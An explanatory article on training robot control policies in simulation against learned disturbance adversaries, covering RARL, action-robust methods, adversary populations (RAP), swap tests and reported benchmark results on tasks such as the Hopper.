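# Training reinforcement learning policies against populations of disturbance adversaries

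## What is a disturbance adversary, and how is a policy trained against one?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot. Robots are slow and they break, so most of the trials happen in a physics simulator, and no simulator matches the world exactly. The real floor may have different friction, the robot may carry a load that nobody modelled, or someone may bump into it. A robot whose controller performed very well in simulation can then fall over in the laboratory. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use the usual term for this problem, the reality gap.

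One remedy is to train a second program, the disturbance adversary, alongside the controller in simulation. The adversary applies limited forces to the robot or limited changes to its commands, and it earns reward when the controller does badly. The controller has to learn its task despite these disturbances. Some methods use a population of adversaries and draw one for each practice run, but they all build on the older scheme with a single adversary.

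### The controller and its training

The Hopper, a one-legged robot simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, is a standard test case. It moves in a vertical plane, and its task is to hop forward without falling. Its body has four rigid links (torso, upper leg, lower leg and foot) connected by three motorized joints.

At each time step, the simulator describes the robot with a *state* of 11 numbers, which include the angles and velocities of its joints. The controller responds with an *action* of three numbers, one for each motor. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number that scores the step by criteria a designer set beforehand. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, in this case a neural network. The *agent* is the policy whose robustness is in question. A *rollout* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one complete run, called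 an episode.

Training aims for a high total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

The usual way to improve the agent is a policy-gradient update. The training program collects rollouts with the current network and estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than the agent normally gets from that state. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more likely. Each adjustment has to be small because the rollouts describe only the policy that produced them. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler method inspired by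 TRPO, computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and ignores any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

### The game between agent and adversary

The adversary is a second neural network. At every step it receives the same state as the agent and outputs a disturbance, for example a push on the Hopper's foot. The next state depends on both outputs. The two networks share one reward with opposite signs, so whatever the agent gains the adversary loses, and the game is zero-sum. Writing π for the agent, ν for the adversary, and s, a and d for state, action and disturbance, the objective is

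max over π, min over ν:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ) ]

where E stands for the average over random starting positions and over any randomness in the two policies. In words, the agent should collect as much discounted reward as it can when the adversary is doing the most damage it can.

Control engineers had long treated nature as an opponent in this way, and Morimoto and Doya brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2005. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep neural networks with a method called RARL, which later work builds on. The exact solution to the game is an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Because the standard ways of computing an equilibrium take time that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, RARL instead alternates between training the policy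 and training the adversary.

Each round of training on the Hopper updates the agent and then the adversary. The training program first freezes the adversary and runs both networks together for a batch of episodes, recording the state, the agent's action, the adversary's force and the reward at each step. It then updates the agent with TRPO, using everything in the record except the force. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the frozen adversary's pushes are effectively part of the environment's physics. After a set number of these updates, the program freezes the agent, collects new episodes, and updates the adversary using the states, the forces and the reward with its sign reversed. Pinto and colleagues ran 500 rounds for the Hopper, starting from random weights in both networks, each of which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. After training, only the agent is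 used on the robot.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent can memorise how to beat a fixed one. Continued learning reduces this risk, but agents still tend to specialise against the one adversary they trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) presents RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations) to address this weakness.

The adversary often learns sensible pushes, and occasionally clever ones. On the Hopper, it pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, it pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushed in the direction the cart was already travelling. The opposite push, which one might expect, would have done less harm because the agent could have steadied the pole just by slowing down.

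### Forces on the body and changes to the action

Pinto and colleagues reason that training against pushes should also help with modelling errors, such as a wrong friction value, because many of these errors act on the robot as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force acts on the robot at the point of contact, against its direction of motion. An agent that copes with every force of that size should cope with the friction error too. The designer decides where the adversary's forces act. The Hopper's adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, while the adversary for the HalfCheetah, a two-legged planar runner, pushes on the torso and both feet. The designer can also aim the adversary at known weak points. A simulated adversary could even do things no motor can, such as change the friction mid-episode.

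The other common form of adversary interferes with the robot's commands rather than its body. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions, each with a strength α between 0 and 1. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the second, the robot executes a blend of the two at every step, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. Suppose α is 0.1, the agent commands a torque of 0.5 and the adversary commands −1. Under replacement, the motor receives 0.5 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the rest. Under blending, it receives 0.35 every time. Replacement resembles a sudden shove, while blending is closer to a steady pull or a robot that weighs more than expected.

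Under replacement, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. Neither is guaranteed under blending, where the best agent may have to randomise its actions.

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on the Hopper, training each configuration from five seeds (random starting points) and testing the results at body masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Blending was often competitive, but its results showed no clear pattern across settings. In most of the other MuJoCo tasks, both versions beat an agent trained without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed the robot during the test.

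This approach is attractive because the designer sets one number instead of listing what might go wrong with the robot. However, its coverage is limited, since an adversary that acts through the motors can only cause disturbances that motors can produce. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, consider the approach better suited to unreliable actions than to lasting errors in the physics.

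### Why the adversary's strength has a limit

An adversary with unlimited force pins the Hopper to the ground every time, so all of the agent's actions score equally badly and it can't learn anything from the rollouts. With a zero-force adversary, training is just ordinary reinforcement learning. The useful range of force lies between these extremes, and the designer normally sets it before training starts. *LiRA* (2024), which learns a disturbance for robots that plan with a model of their surroundings, requires upper and lower limits symmetric around zero, so that the disturbance neither ruins the original task nor biases it in one direction.

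Pinto and colleagues also treat the force limit as a control on how pessimistic the training is. A weak adversary produces episodes slightly worse than average, while a stronger one restricts the agent to the worst few per cent of possible episodes. If the adversary is too strong, the sample becomes so skewed that learning is unstable.

The limit on disturbances matters even more because the adversary tends to use all of it. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) let an adversary alter the aerodynamic coefficients of a small simulated aircraft, and took the limits on the size and speed of the changes from flight data. In the example flight they plot, the adversary mostly stayed at those limits, as expected when larger disturbances are not penalized. The designer's choice of limits therefore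 largely determines how hard the agent's training is.

An adversary's strength depends on more than its force. On the pole-balancing task, the replacement method of Tessler and colleagues produced an agent that did worse than one trained with no adversary. They suggest that α was too high for that task, or that settings tuned on the Hopper did not carry over. An adversary can also be too strong at a reasonable force if it learns faster than the agent. Tessler and colleagues found that performance fell when the adversary received more updates than the agent, although their theory for the replacement version predicts no difference.

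Some methods penalize the adversary for its disturbances. Lee and Lee score it on the ratio between the cost it causes and the squared size of its disturbances, so a larger disturbance improves the score only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the squared size. On a simulated double pendulum, their agent had the lowest cost of all the methods compared at every force level, including one above the training limit. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, penalize their adversary for each time step at which it interferes. As they increased the penalty, the robot's performance first improved, because constant interference had made it overcautious, and then declined, because very rare interference taught it too little.

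### The results of 2017

Pinto and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different seeds. They compared it with TRPO alone, trained without disturbances. On undisturbed runs, the best adversarially trained policy for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, scored 5854, against 5418 for the best ordinary one, and HalfCheetah showed a similar gain. On the Hopper, the best ordinary policy scored slightly higher, 3614 to 3590. Averaged over all 50 policies, adversarial training scored higher on the Hopper too, with much less variation between seeds.

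Those scores measure performance without disturbances. To measure robustness, they tested the trained policies with different robot torso masses and levels of ground friction. Their graphs show that the ordinary policies lose much of their reward as conditions move away from those of training, while the adversarially trained policies lose less. They also froze each trained policy and trained an adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies did better in this test too, but the result is less impressive because they had already trained against similar adversaries.

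The bigger limitation is that the experiments don't test whether random disturbances would have worked just as well as a learned adversary. The baseline was TRPO alone, so the results show only that training with a learned adversary works better than training with no disturbances at all.

### Domain randomization, and where adversaries are in use now

The main alternative to an adversary is *domain randomization*, which means training across simulator settings, such as mass and friction, drawn at random from ranges that a designer chooses. It needs no second network and no game, but its weakness is the choice of ranges. A narrow range misses conditions that the robot will meet, and a broad one can make the controller less accurate, as *ReACT* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots with uneven loads, points out. The random draws also don't depend on which conditions are difficult for the agent,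 whereas training pushes an adversary towards those conditions.

Engineers still train policies against a single learned adversary, and they now tend to compare the results with training on random variation. In simulated flights, aircraft controllers that Marquis and colleagues trained against an adversary for 500 iterations strayed from their path by 4.21 metres on average, against 4.94 metres for controllers trained on random disturbances within the same limits. After only 100 iterations, the adversarially trained controllers did worse, at 5.83 metres against 4.76. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary altered the robot's sensor readings and actions and had its own reward for making the robot unstable, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. In only 20 attempts per policy, the robot managed a test staircase 17 times (85%), against 9 times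 (45%) after domain randomization.

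## Why does a policy trained against one adversary fail against another?

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* explains why one adversary may not be enough with the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always does the same thing in the same state, so the agent learns which way the wind will blow and leans against it. If the adversary blows from the north in some state, the agent never practices against wind from the south there, even though the rules allow both. The agent may also become unstable in still air, because it keeps leaning as if the wind were blowing.

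Adding randomness to the adversary helps less than one might expect. Most policies for continuous control are Gaussian, so the network outputs a mean and a spread, and the program draws each action from that bell curve. Suppose positive actions are wind from the north and negative actions are wind from the south. With a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.1, practically every gust comes from the north, and the agent leans against it as before. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, gusts come from both sides, but because each time step brings a new draw, the average gust over an episode of 1,000 steps is usually within about 0.06 of zero. The agent learns that the wind cancels out and never faces a strong wind from one side for the whole episode.

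To teach the agent about that kind of wind, the adversary would have to choose a side at random before each episode and blow from that side throughout. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over policies from which a player draws one for a whole episode. A Gaussian policy can't represent this strategy because its bell curve has only one peak and it draws again at every step. Two separate adversaries can, if the training program picks one at random for each episode, as RAP does. The paper leaves open whether a single adversary would do as well if its input included a source of randomness.

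### The wind example as a game

An example with invented numbers makes the argument easier to check. Before each episode, the adversary picks a wind, and the agent picks a way of walking without knowing which wind it will face. The agent can brace against a north wind, brace against a south wind, or walk carefully, which is slower but works in both. The table gives the agent's reward in this zero-sum game.

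| Agent's choice | North wind | South wind | Average if both winds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brace south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 |

No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable. If the wind comes from the north, the agent's *best response*, meaning the policy that does best against a fixed opponent, is to brace north and earn 10. The adversary's best response to that is a south wind, which cuts the reward to 0. The agent then braces south, the adversary switches back to a north wind, and the cycle repeats. Careful walking doesn't end the cycle, because as long as the adversary sticks to one wind, a careful walker can gain 3 points by bracing against it.

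Training that alternates between the two networks can get caught in the same cycle. With the adversary fixed on a north wind, the agent learns to brace north. The adversary then trains against that fixed agent and learns to blow from the south. Real networks change gradually and may not complete the cycle, but an agent taken from the end of such a run will still tend to suit the latest adversary, which makes its final rewards look good.

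If the adversary instead tosses a fair coin to choose the wind, bracing either way earns 5 on average and careful walking earns 7, so careful walking becomes the best response. It remains the best response as long as the probability p of a north wind is between 0.3 and 0.7, because bracing north earns 10p on average and bracing south earns 10(1 − p), both below 7 in that range. The adversary gains nothing by changing its coin, because a careful walker earns 7 in both winds. The coin toss and the careful walk therefore form an equilibrium.

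In this equilibrium the agent plays one fixed policy, while the adversary must randomize among winds. Careful walking guarantees the agent 7, more than any other policy guarantees, but the agent can earn 10 against any fixed wind. A designer who wants a single finished controller may therefore still need to train it against more than one adversary.

Whether the agent should randomize too depends on the payoffs. If careful walking earned only 4, the agent would do better to choose between the two braces by coin toss, which would earn an average of 5 in either wind. The agent can also do better by randomizing when the robot executes a blend of the agent's and adversary's actions.

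The order of play also matters when both sides are limited to fixed choices. The agent walks carefully and gets 7 if it has to commit first, but gets 10 if the adversary does. The gap disappears when both sides can randomise. Tessler and colleagues cite a general theorem for zero-sum games, proved by Shapley in 1953 and extended by Maitra and Parthasarathy in 1970, that gives this result under suitable conditions. However, the theorem assumes the players can use distributions other than bell curves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* criticises most earlier work for searching for a stable pair of fixed policies in games that may not have one.

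The table also leaves out a walking robot's ability to notice that it is drifting south and correct for it. An agent that recognised the wind early enough could earn nearly 10 in both cases. But the agents in the RAP experiments remember only their own previous action, so they have little chance of working out which adversary they are facing.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

The wind example shows how training against one adversary could fail. To find out whether it does, one can look for adversaries that hurt the agent more than its own adversary did. At an equilibrium there are none. If π\* and ν\* are the equilibrium policies of the agent and the adversary, and J is the agent's expected reward, then

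J(π, ν\*) ≤ J(π\*, ν\*) ≤ J(π\*, ν)

for every other agent π and every other permitted adversary ν. The right-hand inequality means that replacing the adversary can't lower the agent's reward. If some replacement does lower it, by more than chance would explain, training has not reached an equilibrium.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* checks this with a *swap test*, which runs each agent against adversaries from other training runs that differ only in their seed. Each square in the resulting grid shows the average reward over 20 trials. On the diagonal, agents face the adversaries they trained with, and everywhere else they face unfamiliar ones. All the adversaries have the same force limit and can add at most 0.25 in either direction to a motor command that ranges from −1 to 1.

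Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against that adversary and very poor ones against the adversary from any other seed. Researchers would normally report the reward against the training adversary, so the usual results don't reveal the problem. The paper concludes that training had stopped at a poor local optimum, a point where small changes no longer help either side although much better solutions exist. The wind example suggests another possibility, that no stable pair of fixed policies existed. The swap test can't distinguish between these explanations.

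Agents trained against three adversaries at once did well across the whole grid. An earlier workshop version of *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* more cautiously calls them significantly more robust "on average". Each square in their grid averages the results against all three adversaries from a seed, so two mild adversaries could hide a harmful one. But averaging can't explain the whole difference, because the single-adversary agents did badly against every unfamiliar adversary and would still score badly if their results were averaged.

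The paper raises a more serious objection, that the three adversaries might simply be weaker. This is quite plausible, because every run used the same total amount of simulated experience, so each of the three adversaries trained on only about a third of it. The paper responds that the three-adversary agents also did better than the single-adversary ones when the robot's mass and the friction changed, in tests that no adversary controls. That is good evidence that the agents improved, but it doesn't measure the strength of the adversaries. Each grid contains only one kind of training, so the three-adversary agents were never tested against the adversaries that did so much damage in the other grid. Testing them against those adversaries would be a more direct check.

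### Agents that only work with their training partners

The swap test follows a design from research on games. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents together, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training with different seeds, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another and averaged the players' combined reward over 100 episodes.

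One of their games was laser tag in a small maze. Each player sees only the area around it and scores a point by hitting the other player twice with a beam of light, which sends the target back to a starting position. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on average, while pairs from separate training runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, the score fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The training runs on each map used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed.

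The loss almost vanished in two other games. In a game where players collected apples, mixed pairs scored 146.89 and original pairs scored 147.34. In a game where both players had to reach a destination, the scores were 106.32 and 108.73. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games require no coordination, so a player gains little by adapting to its partner's habits. By the same logic, a robot should specialise most to its training adversary when the right action depends heavily on what the adversary does next.

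In laser tag, unlike the disturbance game, both players can score, and neither earns anything simply by making the other do badly. A policy can therefore specialise to its training opponent even when that opponent isn't hostile. Training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones reduced the losses considerably.

Recent work on driving shows a similar pattern with hostile opponents. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests driving agents against both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, averaging over six learning algorithms. Agents trained with existing adversarial methods often did well against their own attacks and worse against others. These methods are the baselines the paper is trying to beat with its own method, which it presents as more general.

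Adversaries specialise too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests each agent against more than 2,000 learned adversaries, which interfere with what the agent observes. The 5% of adversary settings that do the most damage overlap little from one agent to another. An adversary borrowed from another training run may therefore be far from the worst that an agent could face. A *fresh adversary*, trained from scratch against the trained and frozen agent, is a harder test.

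### Retraining against one adversary and losing to the next

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this harder test to simulated humanoid robots. In one of their games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner was already a strong player and had trained against more than one blocker, since its opponents over at least 680 million time steps were randomly chosen earlier versions of the blocker.

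Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it with PPO. The blocker could observe the game but not the runner's network, and it received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative otherwise. After 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. The new blocker collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched.

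The runner lost to the new blocker because of the particular position of the blocker's body, not just because the blocker behaved strangely. Blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues hid the new blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games. But hiding the position made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, and it lost 78% of the time. Which version of the runner is better depends on the opponent.

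They then retrained the runner against the new blocker that had beaten it. That blocker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. In a second version, the program picked one of the two blockers at random for each episode. This runner also resisted the new blocker and lost much less of its ability against the ordinary one, which won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

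Both defences failed when Gleave and colleagues froze each retrained runner and trained a new blocker against it. The new blockers won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. Training against two opponents therefore gave no general protection, even though the program drew one of them for each episode, as a population method does.

After the retraining, new blockers had to trip the runner by lying flat on the ground, whereas the first had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that work by confusing the runner, and they propose continuing the process with a growing pool of opponents. A later workshop paper, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, conjectures that the remaining weakness comes from too little variety among the training adversaries.

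A disturbance adversary has fewer options than these blockers because it has no body of its own. Gleave and colleagues found that the number of options matters. In a sumo game, their adversaries won much less often when the players were four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, than when they were humanoids, whose joint positions take 24. Attacks on a simple robot such as the Hopper may therefore be harder to find, but the swap test shows that single-adversary agents have serious weaknesses even when the adversary can only nudge the motors.

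## How does training against a sampled population work?

RAP's main experiments use populations of three or five adversaries. The game is much the same as with a single adversary, except that one is chosen at random from the population before each episode.

### One round of training

Suppose the robot is the Hopper and there are three adversaries. The training program gives random starting weights to four neural networks, one for the agent and one for each adversary. At this point the adversaries differ only in those weights.

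The program then picks one of the three adversaries at random, with equal probability, and runs it with the agent until the robot falls or the episode reaches its limit of 1,000 time steps. It records the agent's actions with the rewards, and separately records the adversary's actions with the same rewards but the sign reversed. It does not use this episode to train the other two adversaries.

The program draws again for the next episode and carries on until it has a batch of 100,000 time steps. Only then does it update the networks, using PPO for all four. The agent learns from every episode in the batch, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. With π for the agent and ν₁ to νₙ for the adversaries, the whole procedure is short:

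```
set random weights for π and for ν₁, ..., νₙ
repeat 700 times:
    until the batch holds 100,000 time steps:
        draw i from 1, ..., n with equal probability
        run one episode with π and νᵢ
        store states, agent's actions and rewards for π
        store states, adversary's actions and −rewards for νᵢ
    update π with PPO on all episodes
    update each νᵢ with PPO on its own episodes
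```

Unlike in RARL, each episode serves both sides, and all the networks change at the same time.

The objective is the single-adversary objective averaged over the population:

max over π, min over ν₁, …, νₙ:  (1/n) Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, dₜⁱ) ]

Here dₜⁱ is the disturbance from adversary i at step t. With n = 1, this is the ordinary game against one adversary. Each adversary appears in only one of the n terms, so it learns as a lone adversary would, but from less data. It has no information about the other adversaries and receives no reward for behaving differently from them.

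The adversaries affect each other only through the agent. In the wind example, if two adversaries blow from the north and the agent learns to brace against them, a third can do more damage by blowing from the south. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (RAP) has no explicit term that rewards variety, so it relies on this effect, random starting weights and training noise to produce different adversaries. RAP's developers expect all the adversaries to come out the same if a task has only one way to go wrong.

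Because the agent has too little memory to identify its adversary, it has to learn one way of responding to each state that works well on average across the population. As a next step, the RAP paper suggests training an agent to identify its adversary, because the same skill might help a robot work out the physics of an unfamiliar environment.

### The settings in the experiments

RAP takes its form of disturbance from Tessler and colleagues but combines the agent's and adversary's actions differently. Tessler and colleagues blend the two, so a stronger adversary also weakens the agent's own command. At a strength of 0.1, for instance, an intended torque of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 before the adversary's action is added. RAP instead adds the adversary's action to the agent's full action.

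RAP clips the agent's action to ±1 and the adversary's to ±0.25, cutting off values outside those ranges, and then adds the two. Clipping only the sum would let the agent easily cancel the adversary by outputting values beyond its own limit. For example, if the agent's network outputs 1.5 and the adversary outputs −0.25, the sum is 1.25, which would be clipped to 1, the same action the robot would receive with no adversary. With separate clipping, the agent's 1.5 becomes 1 and the sum is 0.75, so the adversary still has an effect.

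Over 700 rounds, the agent trains on 70 million time steps. If the Hopper never fell, each batch would contain 100 episodes, and each of three adversaries would take part in about 33 of them. Because the draws are random, the actual number would usually be between 24 and 43. An adversary that topples the Hopper early collects fewer time steps per episode than one that lets it finish the episode, so the most harmful adversary may have the least data to learn from.

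The discount factor is 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away still counts about 61% as much as an immediate one. This setting discourages the agent from taking a small immediate gain that makes a fall likely a second or two later.

### Choosing settings when the training reward misleads

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that training doesn't learn, such as how large each update should be. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers choose them by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the highest reward. That doesn't work here, because the reward depends on both the agent and its adversaries. A high reward may mean that the agent is robust or only that its adversaries are weak, and a low reward is just as ambiguous.

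RAP's developers borrowed a procedure from supervised learning, which uses separate data for training, choosing hyperparameters and final testing. They trained agents with different hyperparameters and ran them on validation tasks in which the robot's torso mass and the friction differed from those in training. For the Hopper, they multiplied each by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, a four-legged robot, the factors ran from 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and from 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. For each number of adversaries, they kept the hyperparameters with the best average reward across these tasks.

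The search was small. For the Hopper, it combined two learning rates with three values of a parameter that sets how far PPO relies on observed rather than predicted rewards when it judges an action. The developers trained each of the six combinations from a single seed. They then trained agents with the chosen settings from ten seeds and tested them on eight holdout tasks, which they had not used to choose the settings. These tasks give different friction to different parts of the simulation. In one Hopper test, the torso and leg have the highest friction from the validation range, and the floor, thigh and foot have the lowest.

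This is a much better basis for comparison than the training reward, but it has weaknesses. The seed used in the search is also one of the ten final seeds, so one run in ten had a small advantage on the validation tasks. The holdout tasks use new combinations of friction values, but no value outside the validation range. The procedure also brings back some of the guesswork that a learned adversary is meant to remove, since someone must decide which changes in mass and friction to test. A designer who expected different problems, such as motor delays, might have picked different hyperparameters.

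### Opponents with a hidden identity

Training against a uniformly sampled group of opponents predates RAP. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019) used the same kind of average for games in which the agent doesn't know what type of opponent it has. The opponents are players with their own goals rather than forces on a robot, and the game isn't zero-sum.

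In the test game, the agent is an officer guarding a square area, and the opponent is equally likely to be an ally or an enemy. Each tries to reach its own home base. The officer earns 10 points for tagging an enemy and loses 20 for tagging an ally, so tagging gains points on average only if the chance that the opponent is an enemy exceeds about two thirds. The officer can also use a probe that identifies the opponent correctly 80% of the time, but each probe carries a larger penalty than the last. An enemy can run straight home and risk being recognized, or head towards the ally's base first and then escape into a river, where the officer can't follow.

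The officer estimates the probability that its opponent is an enemy and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each move. This requires a model of how enemies and allies tend to behave. To build one, Shen and How trained several policies for each type of opponent and fitted a single network to their average behavior. Suppose this model predicts that an enemy would turn left 60% of the time in some position and an ally 20% of the time. If the opponent turns left, an estimate of 50% rises to 75%, and tagging becomes worthwhile. An officer trained only against enemies that run straight home would mistake the left turn for the behavior of an ally.

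To get a range of playing styles, Shen and How gave their four opponents different discount factors, from 0.9 for a short-sighted opponent to 0.9995 for a far-sighted one. They trained one officer against all four and four other officers against one opponent each. They then froze each officer and trained a new opponent against it.

The officers trained against a single opponent generally earned more reward during training, and the officer trained against four earned the least. Against the new opponents, the officer trained against four did best. One of the single opponents had the same discount factor as the new ones, 0.99, but the officer trained against it did much worse in the test than in training. A researcher choosing by training reward would have picked the wrong officer. RAP's developers later tried to avoid this problem with their validation tasks.

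Shen and How also built the harder test into training. At intervals, their program adds, removes or swaps an opponent at random, trains a new opponent against the frozen officer, and calculates a score:

ρ = −(officer's reward) + 0.1 × (new opponent's reward) + K

K is the number of opponents in use, and lower scores are better. If the new opponent's reward stays the same, an extra opponent must improve the officer's reward by more than one point to be worth keeping. The program always accepts a change that lowers the score, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre group. Early on, it accepts about 90% of changes that raise the score by 3 points, but by the end it accepts almost none of them.

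With this selection process and the methods for varying the opponents, the officer scored −13.2 in training and −14.4 against a new opponent. An officer trained against a single opponent scored −11.8 in training but −16.5 against a new opponent. Without the selection process, the group-trained officer scored −15.0 and −15.6, so both training against a group and selecting its members seem to help against new opponents. But Shen and How tested only this one small game, and their tables give average rewards without the variation between runs.

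The same experiments are relevant to the idea of giving RAP's agent a memory. Shen and How replaced the explicit probability estimate with a recurrent network, which carries information between steps and could in principle learn to make the estimate itself. The recurrent agent scored −17.7 against a new opponent, compared with −14.4 for the agent with the explicit estimate, so a memory alone may not be enough for an agent to identify its opponent.

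Shen and How's later paper, *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, represents a group of policies in one network, using a hidden variable to produce different behavior. They report better robustness against unfamiliar opponents with less computation than a group of separate networks. This gives some support to the suggestion that one disturbance adversary with a random input might replace a population, although they tested the method in competitive games between players.

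### Other populations of adversaries

RAP's developers describe Active Domain Randomization, a 2019 method, as very closely related to theirs. It also trains a population of adversaries, but they choose the simulator's physical settings instead of interfering with the agent's actions. A separate network called a discriminator provides their reward, and the training method explicitly encourages them to differ from one another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later method that keeps a group of adversaries, as RAP does, but averages over only the k that do the most damage instead of all of them.

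### Ensembles of critics

Some methods described as using an "ensemble" have only one adversary. Their ensemble consists of several *critics*, networks that each estimate how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Disagreement among the critics indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

Pan and Canny (2018), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used this disagreement to make a simulated racing car more cautious. The car's controller scores each action by the critics' estimate minus 0.1 times the variance between them. An action with an estimate of 10 and a variance of 40 scores 6, so the controller prefers one with an estimate of 8 and a variance of 5, which scores 7.5. The adversary adds the variance to its estimates, so it favours actions with uncertain results. They report that the car had far fewer catastrophes, such as collisions, than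 cars trained without an adversary.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both the agent and its single adversary a set of critics, mainly to make training more stable. It adds the critics' disagreement to the agent's estimates instead of subtracting it, which encourages the agent to try uncertain actions, and it reduces this bonus quickly as training goes on. It uses only one policy per player because several might behave in conflicting ways and destabilize learning. In a population of adversaries, conflicting behavior is desirable, since the agent needs to practice against wind from both sides. If the only adversary always blows from the north, extra critics give a steadier estimate of how to walk in a north wind, but the agent gets no practice in a south wind.

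Steadier estimates can still make an agent more robust. Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent, trained an adversary against it and averaged the results over five seeds. On a hopping task, their agents scored 96.6, while the best of the other adversarial methods scored 15.2. On the HalfCheetah running task, their lead was small (312.6 to 292.9) and well within the variation between seeds. All the methods they compared use a single adversary, so the results don't show whether better critics reduce the need for a population. A designer could combine the two ideas by giving several critics to the agent and to every adversary in a population.

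## How much robustness does a population add?

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* compares five ways of training agents on each of three simulated robots: no adversary, one adversary, three adversaries, five adversaries, and domain randomization. Every agent received the same total amount of experience, and each method used ten seeds. The table gives the paper's reported average reward over the eight holdout tests, in which friction differs between parts of the simulation.

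| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The benefit of a population depends heavily on the robot. Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the average by 75% on the Hopper, 7% on the HalfCheetah and 2% on the Ant. Using five instead of one raised it by 13% on the HalfCheetah but gave no gain on the Ant.

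The validation tasks, which change the torso mass as well as the friction, gave similar results. On the Hopper, agents trained against three adversaries scored 2039, compared with 1094 for agents trained against one. On the Ant, the scores were 6432 with three adversaries and 6349 with one. The developers used these tasks to choose hyperparameters, so the holdout tests are the fairer measure.

Training against a single adversary gives less consistent results. On the Hopper, it nearly doubled the holdout average but lowered the validation average from 1182 to 1094. Pinto and colleagues found a benefit on all four tasks for which they plotted learning curves: the Hopper, the HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a simulated swimmer. RAP's developers suspect that the results differ because Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points on the body where their adversary could push.

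### Two kinds of test on the Hopper

On the Hopper, agents trained against three adversaries averaged 1598 across eight tests, but their scores varied sharply. In five tests they scored between 2080 and 2240, nearly twice as much as agents trained against one adversary. In the other three they scored about 600, barely more than the 550 to 560 of agents trained with no adversary. Agents trained against one adversary scored about 500 in those three tests, slightly worse than those trained with none.

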